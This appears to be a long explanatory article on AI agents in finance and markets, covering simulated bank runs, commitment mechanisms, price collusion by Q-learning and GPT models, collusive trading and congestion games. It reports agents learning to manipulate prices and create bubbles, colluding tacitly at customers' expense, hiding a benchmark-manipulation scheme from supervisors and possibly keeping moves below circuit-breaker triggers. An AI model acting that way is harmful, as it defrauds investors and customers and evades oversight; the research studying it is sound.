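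The first experiment used Q-learning investors, which did not know the formula and had to learn what each choice paid by trying it. After 500,000 episodes of training, they all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. At that value, an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if each of the others decided by tossing a coin. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if it is the better bet under this kind of uncertainty. In this version of the game, the Q-learners panicked only when θ was between 0.5 and 0.56.

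The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, each given the same prompt, which included the formula. Where two equilibria exist, they often failed to settle on either, with some redeeming and others staying. When θ was 0.55, the investors that stayed expected the others to choose the better outcome. Some of those that redeemed expected the others to play safe, while others assumed even odds or guarded against the worst case. They generally calculated the tipping point correctly, but differed in how they thought the others might act. This suggests that sharing a model does not always lead to herding.

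Anand and colleagues then changed the fund so that its assets doubled with probability θ and otherwise became worthless. The average return was unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before. The language models did, but the Q-learners redeemed much more often, even at values of θ where staying was the dominant strategy.

Their learning rule explains why. After each episode, a Q-learner's new estimate of an action's value is 90% of its old estimate plus 10% of the latest reward. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so that staying is worth 1.6 on average. A Q-learner's accurate estimate of 1.6 falls to 1.44 after one failure and to about 0.94 after five in a row. Redeeming pays a certain 1, so it now looks better, and the Q-learner stays only when it experiments. A run of five failures has a probability of only about 1 in 3,000, but training is long enough for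 such runs to happen. The Q-learners also experiment less as training goes on, so they get fewer chances to correct the mistake. Each one that redeems lowers the payoff for those that stay, making them more likely to redeem too.

In a further version, each investor saw only a private, slightly inaccurate signal of θ. Theory predicts a single equilibrium, in which investors redeem if their signal is below about 0.57. The language models followed this rule closely, but the Q-learners redeemed too often when the signals were less precise. Uncertainty about the economy thus helped the language models coordinate, because it gave them one obvious way to think about what the others would do.

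Anand and colleagues conclude that the type of AI is a major influence on financial stability. But the language models had the payoff formula and the Q-learners did not, so some of the difference between them may come from what the investors knew rather than how they were built. It is also uncertain whether the language models would repeat their success with private signals on a problem that looked less like a textbook one. The prompt closely resembled a standard problem in economic theory, and some of the models recognised it as one in their reasoning. Anand and colleagues tested reworded prompts only for the basic game.

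### Can commitments stop a run?

Fu and colleagues studied runs that last several rounds, where early decisions change the situation for everyone else. In their bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays them first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. In a second game, eight lenders decide, as their loans fall due, whether to demand repayment or give the borrower more time. In a third, 15 backers decide whether to pledge money to a crowdfunding project that needs 14 pledges to go ahead.

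Seven language models played each game five times, with copies of one model in every role. At first the agents could not communicate or make agreements. Fu and colleagues then tried three kinds of commitment, all voluntary and enforced by the simulation. The bank, borrower or project founder could pay participants to commit, it could ask them to commit without payment, or the participants could form their own coalition. The table shows the share of the 35 episodes that ended in failure.

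| | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreement | Participants' coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt repayment | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Crowdfunding failed less often because a backer who waits leaves the project no worse off, while a depositor who withdraws weakens the bank. Paid commitments worked less well than the others in the two debt games because a bank that promises payments adds to its own debts, so it made few offers. In crowdfunding, paid commitments got the most projects launched, but the average total payoff was higher under the unpaid agreement and the coalition.

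No model was safe in every game. DeepSeek's model prevented the bank from failing in all five baseline episodes but failed in all five episodes of the debt game. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the bank failed in all five episodes without commitments and survived all five with a coalition. With OpenAI's two models, the bank survived only one of ten episodes with a coalition. The experiment did not test a mixture of models, which a bank's customers would presumably use.

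Episodes also succeeded more often when participants committed funds early. When they had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Part of the difference is automatic, because participants cannot withdraw committed money. But commitments also made the other agents less inclined to withdraw. In bank runs with coalitions, uncommitted depositors estimated their chance of withdrawing at about 20% in each round, while without any mechanism the estimates rose towards 53%.

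The baseline failure rates are weak evidence of how often real banks would fail if AI agents managed people's deposits. Fu and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers so that failure would be likely unless the agents coordinated, and they had no human players for comparison. Their method of recording decisions may also have produced extra withdrawals, because each agent stated a probability of withdrawing and the simulation then used that probability to draw its action at random. An agent that states 5% in each of 12 rounds has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point. The comparison between mechanisms is more informative than the failure rates, because every version used the same method.

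### Manipulation

Agents in a run do badly because they fail to cooperate. But speculators may need to cooperate to manipulate a price, and everyone else suffers if they succeed.

Suppose a share trades at 100, and each share bought raises the price by 1 while each share sold lowers it by 1. Two speculators buy five shares each, paying 105 per share on average and raising the price to 110. Trend-followers notice the rise and buy eight shares, which takes the price to 118. The speculators then sell all ten shares at an average of 113 and make 80 in total. The price drops to 108, so the trend-followers sell their eight shares, which returns it to 100. They bought at an average of 114 and sold at an average of 104, so they lose the 80 that the speculators gained. Without the trend-followers, the speculators would have sold at the same average price they paid and made nothing.

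*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) studies a richer version of this scheme, with trend-followers, a few well-informed speculators, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means. The speculators can create a bubble by buying together and then profit by selling together. They can also do the reverse, driving the price too low and then buying back.

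The speculators find it hard to keep to such a plan. In the example, they make 40 each if they sell together at the top. If one sells all its shares first, it makes 52.5 and leaves the other with 27.5. Each therefore wants to sell early, and if both sell before the trend-followers have bought, neither makes anything. Trading repeatedly might help if the speculators could punish one that broke the plan. But according to Dou, punishment is weak when no large bubble has formed.

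AI speculators overcame both obstacles in simulations. Dou and his co-authors trained them by reinforcement learning and gave them a planning component so they could account for how a trade now would affect the market later. The agents learned rules that used price movements as triggers, and they coordinated without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then profited from them. This is more worrying than an accidental crash, because agents that learn from profits have no reason to stop. These strategies do depend on trend-followers who keep losing money without changing their approach, and human investors might learn to stay away.

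An agent acting alone can also profit from manipulating a price if it holds a contract tied to a benchmark, a published figure such as a closing price that other contracts use to determine payments. Suppose the contract pays the agent $100 for every point on the closing price. If the agent can raise the close by two points with trades that lose $50, it makes $150 overall. An agent that a firm trains to maximise total profit could discover this strategy without any notion of fraud. A supervisor who looked only at its share trades would see small losses and might blame them on poor trading.

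Runs and manipulation need opposite remedies. Communication and enforceable commitments helped depositors in Fu and colleagues' study keep their money in the bank, but they would also help two speculators agree on when to sell. Whether informed traders can collude in other ways, such as by competing less with each other, is part of the broader question of collusion in markets.

### How far have AI agents spread in finance?

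Automated trading is old and widespread. By 2010, a handful of high-frequency accounts did about a third of the trading in the E-mini. Anand and colleagues write that Q-learning is also widely used in algorithmic trading. Much less is known about AI agents that decide on their own what to buy and sell.

For ordinary investors, AI mostly gives advice. Fu and colleagues mention Ma Xiaocai, an assistant from the Chinese company Ant Group that recommends investment products to tens of millions of users, and a Credit Karma app inside ChatGPT that suggests credit products. *Machine Spirits* cites British figures showing that 56% of adults had used AI to help manage their money in the previous 12 months, and that 37% of those users had used it for investment research and recommendations.

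These figures are most relevant to herding, because people who follow the same advice can all sell at once even if they place the trades themselves. They are weaker evidence for runs between AI agents, because a person who reads the advice may wait, ask a friend or ignore it. The manipulative strategies in Dou's simulations require agents that learn from the results of their own trades, which a chatbot that recommends funds does not normally do.

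Central banks have begun to study the risks before such agents become common. *Ex Machina* was written by four economists, two of whom work at Germany's central bank and the European Central Bank but wrote in a personal capacity. The paper cites earlier work on the subject from the Bank of England.

### Circuit breakers, gates and kill switches

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. In 2010, one halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds because waiting orders could have moved the price by more than six index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the halt, and the market then reopened with an auction. Prices began to recover straight afterwards, which suggests that buyers existed and needed a moment to come forward. But this was only one event, and prices might have recovered without the halt.

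A pause gives people and programs time to notice that a price is wrong. It is less useful against a run, where depositors may be right to leave if they expect others to do so. A gate, which limits how many investors can redeem, addresses that reason for leaving. Suppose the manager of Anand and colleagues' fund, with θ at 0.6, allows no more than 15 redemptions. Even if all 15 take place, those who stay get about 1.07, more than the 1 they would get by redeeming. Staying is then the better choice whatever the others do, so a run is no longer an equilibrium.

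However, to set the gate in the right place, the manager has to know how strong the economy is. At θ = 0.52, staying in the fund is no longer worthwhile once seven others redeem, so a gate at 15 redemptions would come too late. A gate also stops investors from withdrawing money they need for ordinary reasons.

A kill switch, which shuts down a particular program, would have suited the flash crash, because one firm could have stopped its own sell order. In a bank run, there is no single program to shut down, because each agent is doing what its principal would want, and shutting them all down would amount to closing the bank. Manipulation is even harder to stop this way. Dou's speculators exchanged no messages, so a supervisor would have to infer the scheme from their trades, and agents that plan ahead could learn to keep price movements just below the level that triggers a halt.

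## Do pricing and trading agents learn to collude?

Economists and competition lawyers define "collusion" differently. Economists say sellers collude when they keep prices or profits above the competitive level and the threat of punishment stops each of them from undercutting the rest. Lawyers use the word only when the sellers have agreed to do this. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each owner has learned that the other will match any price cut within the hour. Both keep their prices high without ever speaking. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is generally legal. If the owners had agreed on those prices by phone, they would have formed an illegal cartel, although drivers would have paid the same.

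AI agents can fall into this gap because they may arrive at high prices without exchanging anything except prices. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, complained that a study of simulated traders used variants of the word "collusion" 322 times while ruling out any agreement, communication or intent. That is a fair point about the legal term, but it leaves open the economic question of whether the traders profit at other people's expense.

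Some researchers use the word even more loosely, for any algorithmic prices above the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) follows this usage but warns that not all high algorithmic prices are collusion. Sellers may also charge too much because they have learned badly, in which case no threat is keeping prices high.

### The profit-gain measure

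Researchers often measure how close sellers come to acting as one firm with the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 if they earn what a single owner of all the firms would.

Most of the pricing experiments below use the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply, and a seller that cuts its price wins some but not all of its rival's customers. Under competition, both charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3 each per period. A single owner would charge about 1.92 for both products and earn 33.75 on each. The profit gain is the sellers' extra profit over the competitive level, divided by the extra profit a single owner would earn. If each seller earns 28, the profit gain is 5.7/11.5, or about 0.5.

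If both sellers are charging the monopoly price and one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 41.2 for one period, about 7 more than before, while its rival's profit falls to 20. If both then charge the competitive price, the seller earns about 11 less per period than it did at the monopoly price, so the prospect of even a short price war can deter a patient seller. Researchers cannot tell from the profit gain alone whether such a threat exists, so they have to disturb the market and see what happens.

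### Sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that made the subject prominent. Two sellers using Q-learning each chose from 15 prices. They knew only what both had charged in the previous period and could not communicate. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, with a profit gain of about 85%.

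After the sellers' behaviour had stabilised, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. The rival's price fell on average from 1.78 to about 1.47, the competitive price, and both sellers were usually back at their original prices after about five periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On the profit scale used above, the cut gained 3.5 at first and lost 20.8 afterwards.

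In a 2024 article, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied a real market, German petrol stations. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software were just better at following demand, it should have helped a lone adopter too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. But the researchers had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. The margins also don't show whether the programs had learned anything, because a fixed rule that matches every price cut within minutes would also leave a rival with little reason to cut.

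### Do the sellers really punish each other?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt that the price war in the forced-cut test is a punishment. In one of their own tests, they stopped the trained sellers from learning further and forced one seller in each pair to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival dropped its price, just as it did after a cut. This is odd behaviour for a cartel, but the price war could still be a punishment, because a strategy can punish every departure from the usual price and still deter undercutting.

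Two other results are harder to reconcile with deterrence. The researchers matched each trained seller with a scripted one that charged a high price until its rival undercut it, then charged the competitive price from then on. Within four periods, 77% of the trained sellers undercut it and permanently lost a cooperative partner. The researchers also calculated the most profitable response to each trained seller's strategy. A single price cut followed by a return to the old behaviour rarely raised profits, but a seller free to plan any sequence of prices could earn 17.5% more on average. Both sellers were already playing their most profitable response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The gain was 10.4% in five pairs trained under conditions closer to the original experiment.

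On this account, prices stay high because the sellers stop experimenting before they find these better plans. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about what it regularly observes but may be wrong about actions it never tries. In 89% of pairs, every possible combination of last period's prices eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices. These sellers would have returned there after any disturbance, which explains why high prices returned after a cut.

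The choice of algorithm matters, however. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), Q-learning settled on a rule that answers a price cut with one period of the competitive price and then cooperates again, which makes cooperation worthwhile for a competitor. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern form of reinforcement learning that can set any price instead of choosing from a short list. In 36% of simulations, the learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the others, a deviation typically gained only hundredths of a percent. The 36% may still overstate how often the punishments work, because a one-period test can miss longer deviations that are profitable, as it did for the Q-learners.

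Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If prices stay high because sellers have stopped experimenting, more experimentation should lower them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites work in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude. The number of available prices also matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave sellers 200 prices to choose from instead of 15, the average price fell from 64% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 23%.

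### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices in a market without first being trained in it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for itself to read in the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or that the rival was a computer.

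The researchers instructed some agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and reminded others that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both groups charged more than the competitive price. The first group earned close to the monopoly profit, and some of its agents charged more than the monopoly price. The table gives average results over the last 50 periods for three other versions of the experiment, with the profit gain calculated from the profits.

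| Sellers | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording, told to prefer early profits | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability wording | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

In the GPT-5.2 runs from February 2026, the tendency persisted after two years of progress in language models, but profits ended up further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's had with the same wording. A few runs with very high prices and poor profits seem to have lowered GPT-5.2's average, since its median profit corresponds to a gain of 0.60.

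Fish and colleagues read the agents' plans to find out why the agents kept prices high. They then went back to early periods of the experiment and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence they had chosen. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore influence prices, but the effect is small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences explicitly expressed concern about a price war.

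The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker. When one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was about 1 cent lower with the profitability wording and 0.2 cents lower with the undercutting wording. A response that small would not by itself make undercutting unprofitable. The instruction to prefer early profits hardly changed prices, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. If fear of retaliation was keeping prices up, the instruction should have lowered them, because a seller that cares less about the future has less to fear from a price war. However, the instruction was vague and did not specify how much less a later profit was worth.

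All these agents could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language-model agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### How traders can profit by holding back

Traders with private information can collude by trading less on it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using a simpler market than the one in their later work, where speculators learned to create bubbles. Each period runs as follows.

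1. A new short-lived asset goes on sale, such as an option that is about to expire. The informed speculators, of whom there are two in the basic version, know exactly what it will pay.
2. Each speculator places an order without seeing the other's. Noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, place a random order.
3. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price, trying to keep both its own holdings and its pricing errors small. Another group of investors ignores the news and simply buys when the price is below the asset's usual value and sells when it is above.
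4. The asset pays out, the speculators learn their profits, and the next period begins with a new asset.

Suppose the asset usually pays 100, but the speculators know that it will pay 112 today. Suppose also that there are no noise traders for now, and that each unit the speculators buy raises the price by 1.

| Units bought | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (competition) | 108 | 16 and 16 |
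| 3 and 3 (cartel) | 106 | 18 and 18 |
| 4.5 and 3 (one deviates) | 107.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means holding back. Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning agents and found that the agents earned more than competitive profits across a wide range of conditions. The agents did this in two different ways, depending on how much an agent could learn from the price.

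### Price triggers

The speculators never see each other's orders, but they see the last price. If the asset paid 112 and its price was only 106, both probably held back. A price of 107.5 suggests that one of them did not. In a price-trigger strategy, traders hold back until the price moves further than expected, then trade aggressively for a while as punishment. Noise traders can also push the price past the trigger, so punishment sometimes follows when nobody has cheated.

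Q-learning agents can find this strategy without understanding it. While they experiment at random, large orders look best. Once both agents always place large orders, profits drop, and so do the agents' estimates of what large orders are worth. Occasional experiments then show that small orders are more profitable after a moderate price move. When both agents place small orders, the price again moves moderately, so they keep placing small orders. After a large price move, they still estimate that a large order is best, and the large orders they place act as the punishment.

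Dou and colleagues tested the trained agents by adding unexpected noise orders. The agents ignored a tiny one, but three larger ones, from about 2.5% to 15% of a speculator's usual order, all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading, as expected if all three had crossed the same threshold. In another test, the extra profit disappeared when agents were trained without seeing the previous price. This is better evidence of strategy than the forced price cuts in the goods market, because it shows that the agents need the information on which the punishment relies. However, the researchers checked only whether small changes of strategy were profitable, so they could have missed a longer plan of the kind that worked against the Q-learning sellers.

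Price triggers emerged when noise trading was light and many investors ignored the news. The profit gain was then about 0.75, but the agents' profits in the simulation were only about 10% above the competitive level. In the example above, even a perfect cartel earns only an eighth more than competing speculators. In the goods market, where a monopoly earns 50% more than competing sellers, the same profit gain would mean profits nearly 40% above the competitive level.

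### Bad luck and abandoned strategies

When noise trading is heavy, a speculator can infer little from the price about what the other speculator did, so price triggers stop working. The agents still earned more than competitive profits because they had learned to be too cautious.

Suppose the noise traders also buy and push the price up by another 20. This costs a speculator that bought 4.5 units 90, but one that bought 3 units only 60. A large loss can make an agent permanently avoid large orders, much as runs of bad luck made the Q-learning investors in Anand and colleagues' fund redeem when they should have stayed. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because an agent that overestimates the value of an order keeps placing it, which brings the estimate back down. Over time the agents abandon aggressive strategies that would have been profitable, and they all benefit because they all do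 this. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the price-trigger kind collusion through "artificial intelligence".

The researchers showed the difference by making one agent trade more aggressively for one period. With heavy noise, that agent earned more and its rival earned less, but the rival did not react afterwards. Nothing deterred the agent from trading this way again, yet it returned to its cautious strategy. The learning bias also dominated when few investors ignored the news, however light the noise trading was. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so even competing speculators have to trade cautiously, and the price is again mostly noise.

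As noise increases, the profit gain first falls because price triggers work less well, then rises as the bias grows stronger. Making the agents value future profits more increases collusion when noise is light but has little effect when it is heavy, which fits an explanation that involves no threats.

The economists call the biased outcome an experience-based equilibrium. Each agent's estimates match its experience of what it regularly does but may be wrong about everything else, which makes the concept closely related to the sellers' self-confirming equilibrium. The economists prove that such an equilibrium exists at every level of noise and can support any degree of restraint from just short of competition to a full cartel. The concept therefore explains how the extra profits can last but not how large they will be.

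Both kinds of collusion make the market less liquid, meaning that it absorbs orders less easily, and make prices less informative. In the example, the price moves 8 of the 12 points from the asset's usual value to its actual value when the speculators compete, but only 6 when they form a cartel. With light noise, almost all of the speculators' gains came from the investors who ignored the news. With heavy noise, about four fifths came from those investors and the rest from the noise traders.

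### Would this happen outside a simulation?

Learning can take an unrealistically long time. Frick's algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, which is nearly six years for a shop that changes its price hourly, or five weeks for an online seller that changes it every minute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their sellers for two million periods, or 228 years at one price an hour. The trading agents took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* states that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing.

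Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their agents in simulated markets first, as hedge funds already do with programs that execute trades. But agents from two firms that train separately will not have trained against each other. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from separate training runs, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse, although their sellers partly recovered after tens of thousands more periods of learning. The traders' learning bias might survive a change of opponent better, since an agent that has become too cautious does not depend on a particular partner's response. Language models avoid the problem because they need no training in the market, and they raised prices within 300 periods.

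Results may also depend on the agents being alike. In a March 2025 draft of the trading paper, Dou and colleagues called identical algorithms "instrumental, though not necessary" to collusion. They argued that a trader would not switch to a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This argument assumes that traders already hold back for their common good, which is what it is supposed to explain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that differences in patience undermine collusion, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting.

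Language models appear less fragile in this respect. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profitability wording and the other the undercutting wording, both charged more than the competitive price. But the seller with the undercutting wording earned more than the other, so firms that test different prompts might gradually adopt the one that leads to lower prices. However, many firms may end up using the same model, and *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses in theory how this can help two sellers collude. Most of this research involves two sellers, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that collusion among people is harder to sustain with more firms. The trading agents' profit gain likewise shrank as the number of speculators grew towards nine.

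### Competition law in late 2026

In late 2026 the main prohibitions on collusion in the US and the EU still depended on some form of agreement or contact between firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans anti-competitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Neither prevents a firm from watching its rivals' prices and adapting to them on its own. Dou and colleagues conclude that current law leaves AI collusion largely unaddressed, in financial markets as well as goods markets.

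Using an algorithm does not excuse an agreement between competitors to fix prices, however. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee, so the firm that controls it remains liable. Shared software can also provide the contact between competitors that the law requires. Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system, sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from that practice.

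In the US, the Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords shared private data through its rent-setting software and so avoided competing. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It bars firms from using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into following its prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

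These rules fit software that connects competitors better than they fit agents that learn separately. If two shopkeepers each ask a language model to maximise profit and the models settle on high prices, the shopkeepers have not agreed to anything and may not know what has happened. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no, although the same model had raised prices in their experiments.

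A rule on algorithm design would not require proof of an agreement, but it could backfire. Limiting what trading agents can remember might prevent price triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could strengthen the learning bias. For pricing agents, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose tests before deployment, such as pairing an agent with unfamiliar rivals. An agent that kept prices high only with its training partner would pass that test but could still learn to do the same with a new rival after deployment.

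## What happens when AI agents share roads, power grids and computing?

When sellers' agents collude, their cooperation harms customers. On roads, power lines and computing clusters, the more common problem is that agents interfere with each other. Game theorists model this with congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources and each resource gets worse as more players use it.

Agents that share roads, power grids or computing can do badly because each gains by adding to the crowd, which is a social dilemma. They can also do badly because they think alike and all make the same choice at once, or because some never act. You can't tell the cause from the average delay, but the cause matters because charging agents for the harm they do to others helps only with the social dilemma.

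### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a train station. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half the drivers choose it and an hour if they all do.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster unless everyone takes it. So everyone takes it, and everyone needs an hour. If a planner sent half the drivers each way, the wide road would still take an hour but the narrow road would take only half an hour, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. No other split gives a lower average, because if x is the share of drivers on the narrow road, the average is x · x + (1 − x) · 1, which is lowest at x = 1/2.

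The price of anarchy measures this loss. It is the average travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest average a planner could achieve, which here is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Mathematicians have proved that it cannot exceed 4/3 on any road network where the travel time on every road rises in a straight line with traffic. It can be higher when delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road took x⁴ hours, everyone would still use it, but the best split would average about 0.47 hours, for a price of anarchy of about 2.15. Real cities may lose less than these examples suggest. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate for Singapore that puts an upper limit on the price of anarchy of between 1.11 and 1.22.

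### Tolls and Braess's paradox

A driver who joins the narrow road slows down everyone else on it but has no reason to care, and a toll can provide one. If a road takes ℓ(x) hours when it carries traffic x, the right toll is x · ℓ′(x), the total delay that one more driver imposes on the others. With such tolls, the planner's best traffic pattern becomes an equilibrium, as *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) explains. On Pigou's narrow road, the travel time and the toll are both x, so they add up to 2x. Drivers stop joining when 2x reaches 1, the travel time on the other road, at x = 1/2.

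The toll alone leaves no driver better off. Someone on the narrow road now drives for half an hour and pays a toll worth another half hour, so the total is still equivalent to one hour. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, which averages the equivalent of 1/4 hour per driver, the same amount by which average travel time falls from 1 hour to 3/4. Drivers benefit only if someone returns the money to them. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) makes this point for such tolls in general. The toll also works only if whoever chooses the route takes it into account, and an AI agent instructed only to arrive as early as possible would ignore it.

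In 1968 Dietrich Braess described a network in which a new road makes every trip longer. Drivers choose between two routes, each with a wide stretch that takes an hour and a narrow stretch that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. They split evenly, and the trip takes 90 minutes. The city then builds a very fast link between the midpoints of the routes, which lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. This route is never slower than the old ones, so everyone takes it, and the trip now takes two hours. All the drivers would be better off if they ignored the link, but none gains by ignoring it alone. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* found seven streets in a model of London and twelve in a model of New York whose closure would reduce delays, although the list depends on where the trips start and end.

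In a congestion game, players who switch one at a time, each to an option that is better for them, eventually reach an equilibrium. They may never reach one if they all switch at the same moment.

### Two roads and one warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested language-model agents in a congestion game with no social dilemma. N drivers choose between two identical roads, and a road with n drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If 50 drivers split evenly, each needs 60 minutes, and a driver who switched alone would need 61.6. The even split is therefore both an equilibrium and the best possible outcome.

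The drivers were 50 separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, run without extended reasoning. Each agent chose a road every morning for 60 simulated days. Before choosing, it received the day's traffic broadcast and a record of its own roads and travel times from the last five days. The researchers tested four different broadcasts and ran the simulation ten times with each.

| Broadcast | Average travel time (minutes) | Average share of drivers on the busier road |
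|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 98% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | 73% |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | 63% |
| The same tip, plus a warning | 95 | 97% |

If every agent had tossed a coin to choose a road, the average would have been 60.8 minutes. Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents on the slow road switched the next morning, which moved the traffic jam to the other road. The warning caused a different problem. It was that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Most agents then stayed on the crowded road to avoid congestion that never developed on the recommended one.

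With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, an agent on the busy road needed 95.2 minutes. If it alone had switched roads, it would have needed 26.4 minutes. None of the ten groups corrected such an uneven split, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

Incentives cannot explain this, because any agent that switched roads would have helped both itself and the drivers it left behind. The crowded state is therefore not an equilibrium, which raises doubts about how well game theory describes such agents. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the crowding to copies of one model reacting alike to the same message. They found support for this when they warned only some of the agents and gave the rest the previous day's travel times. In groups of 20, travel time averaged 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of agents that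 saw the travel times chose the less crowded road, compared with about 4% of those that heard the warning. At these rates, warning 30% of agents would put about half the drivers on each road. A navigation service could deliberately create this even split by giving drivers different information.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini also did better with reasoning on, averaging 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But more reasoning does not reliably prevent crowding, because the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even with the bare tip and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts told agents to think about how other drivers might respond, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

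A similar reminder helped in an earlier simulation. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) had 40 language-model commuters choose when to leave for work over 40 days. They shared one road with a bottleneck that let through one car a minute. Arrivals ended up spread between about 8:30 and 9:07, close to the textbook pattern of 8:24 to 9:04, and the share of late arrivals fell from over 40% to 16%. The prompt reminded agents that others were adjusting too, and without that reminder they tended to leave earlier and earlier. But the prompt also made these agents, unlike Ezaki's, reluctant to change their plans, which helped identical agents make different choices.

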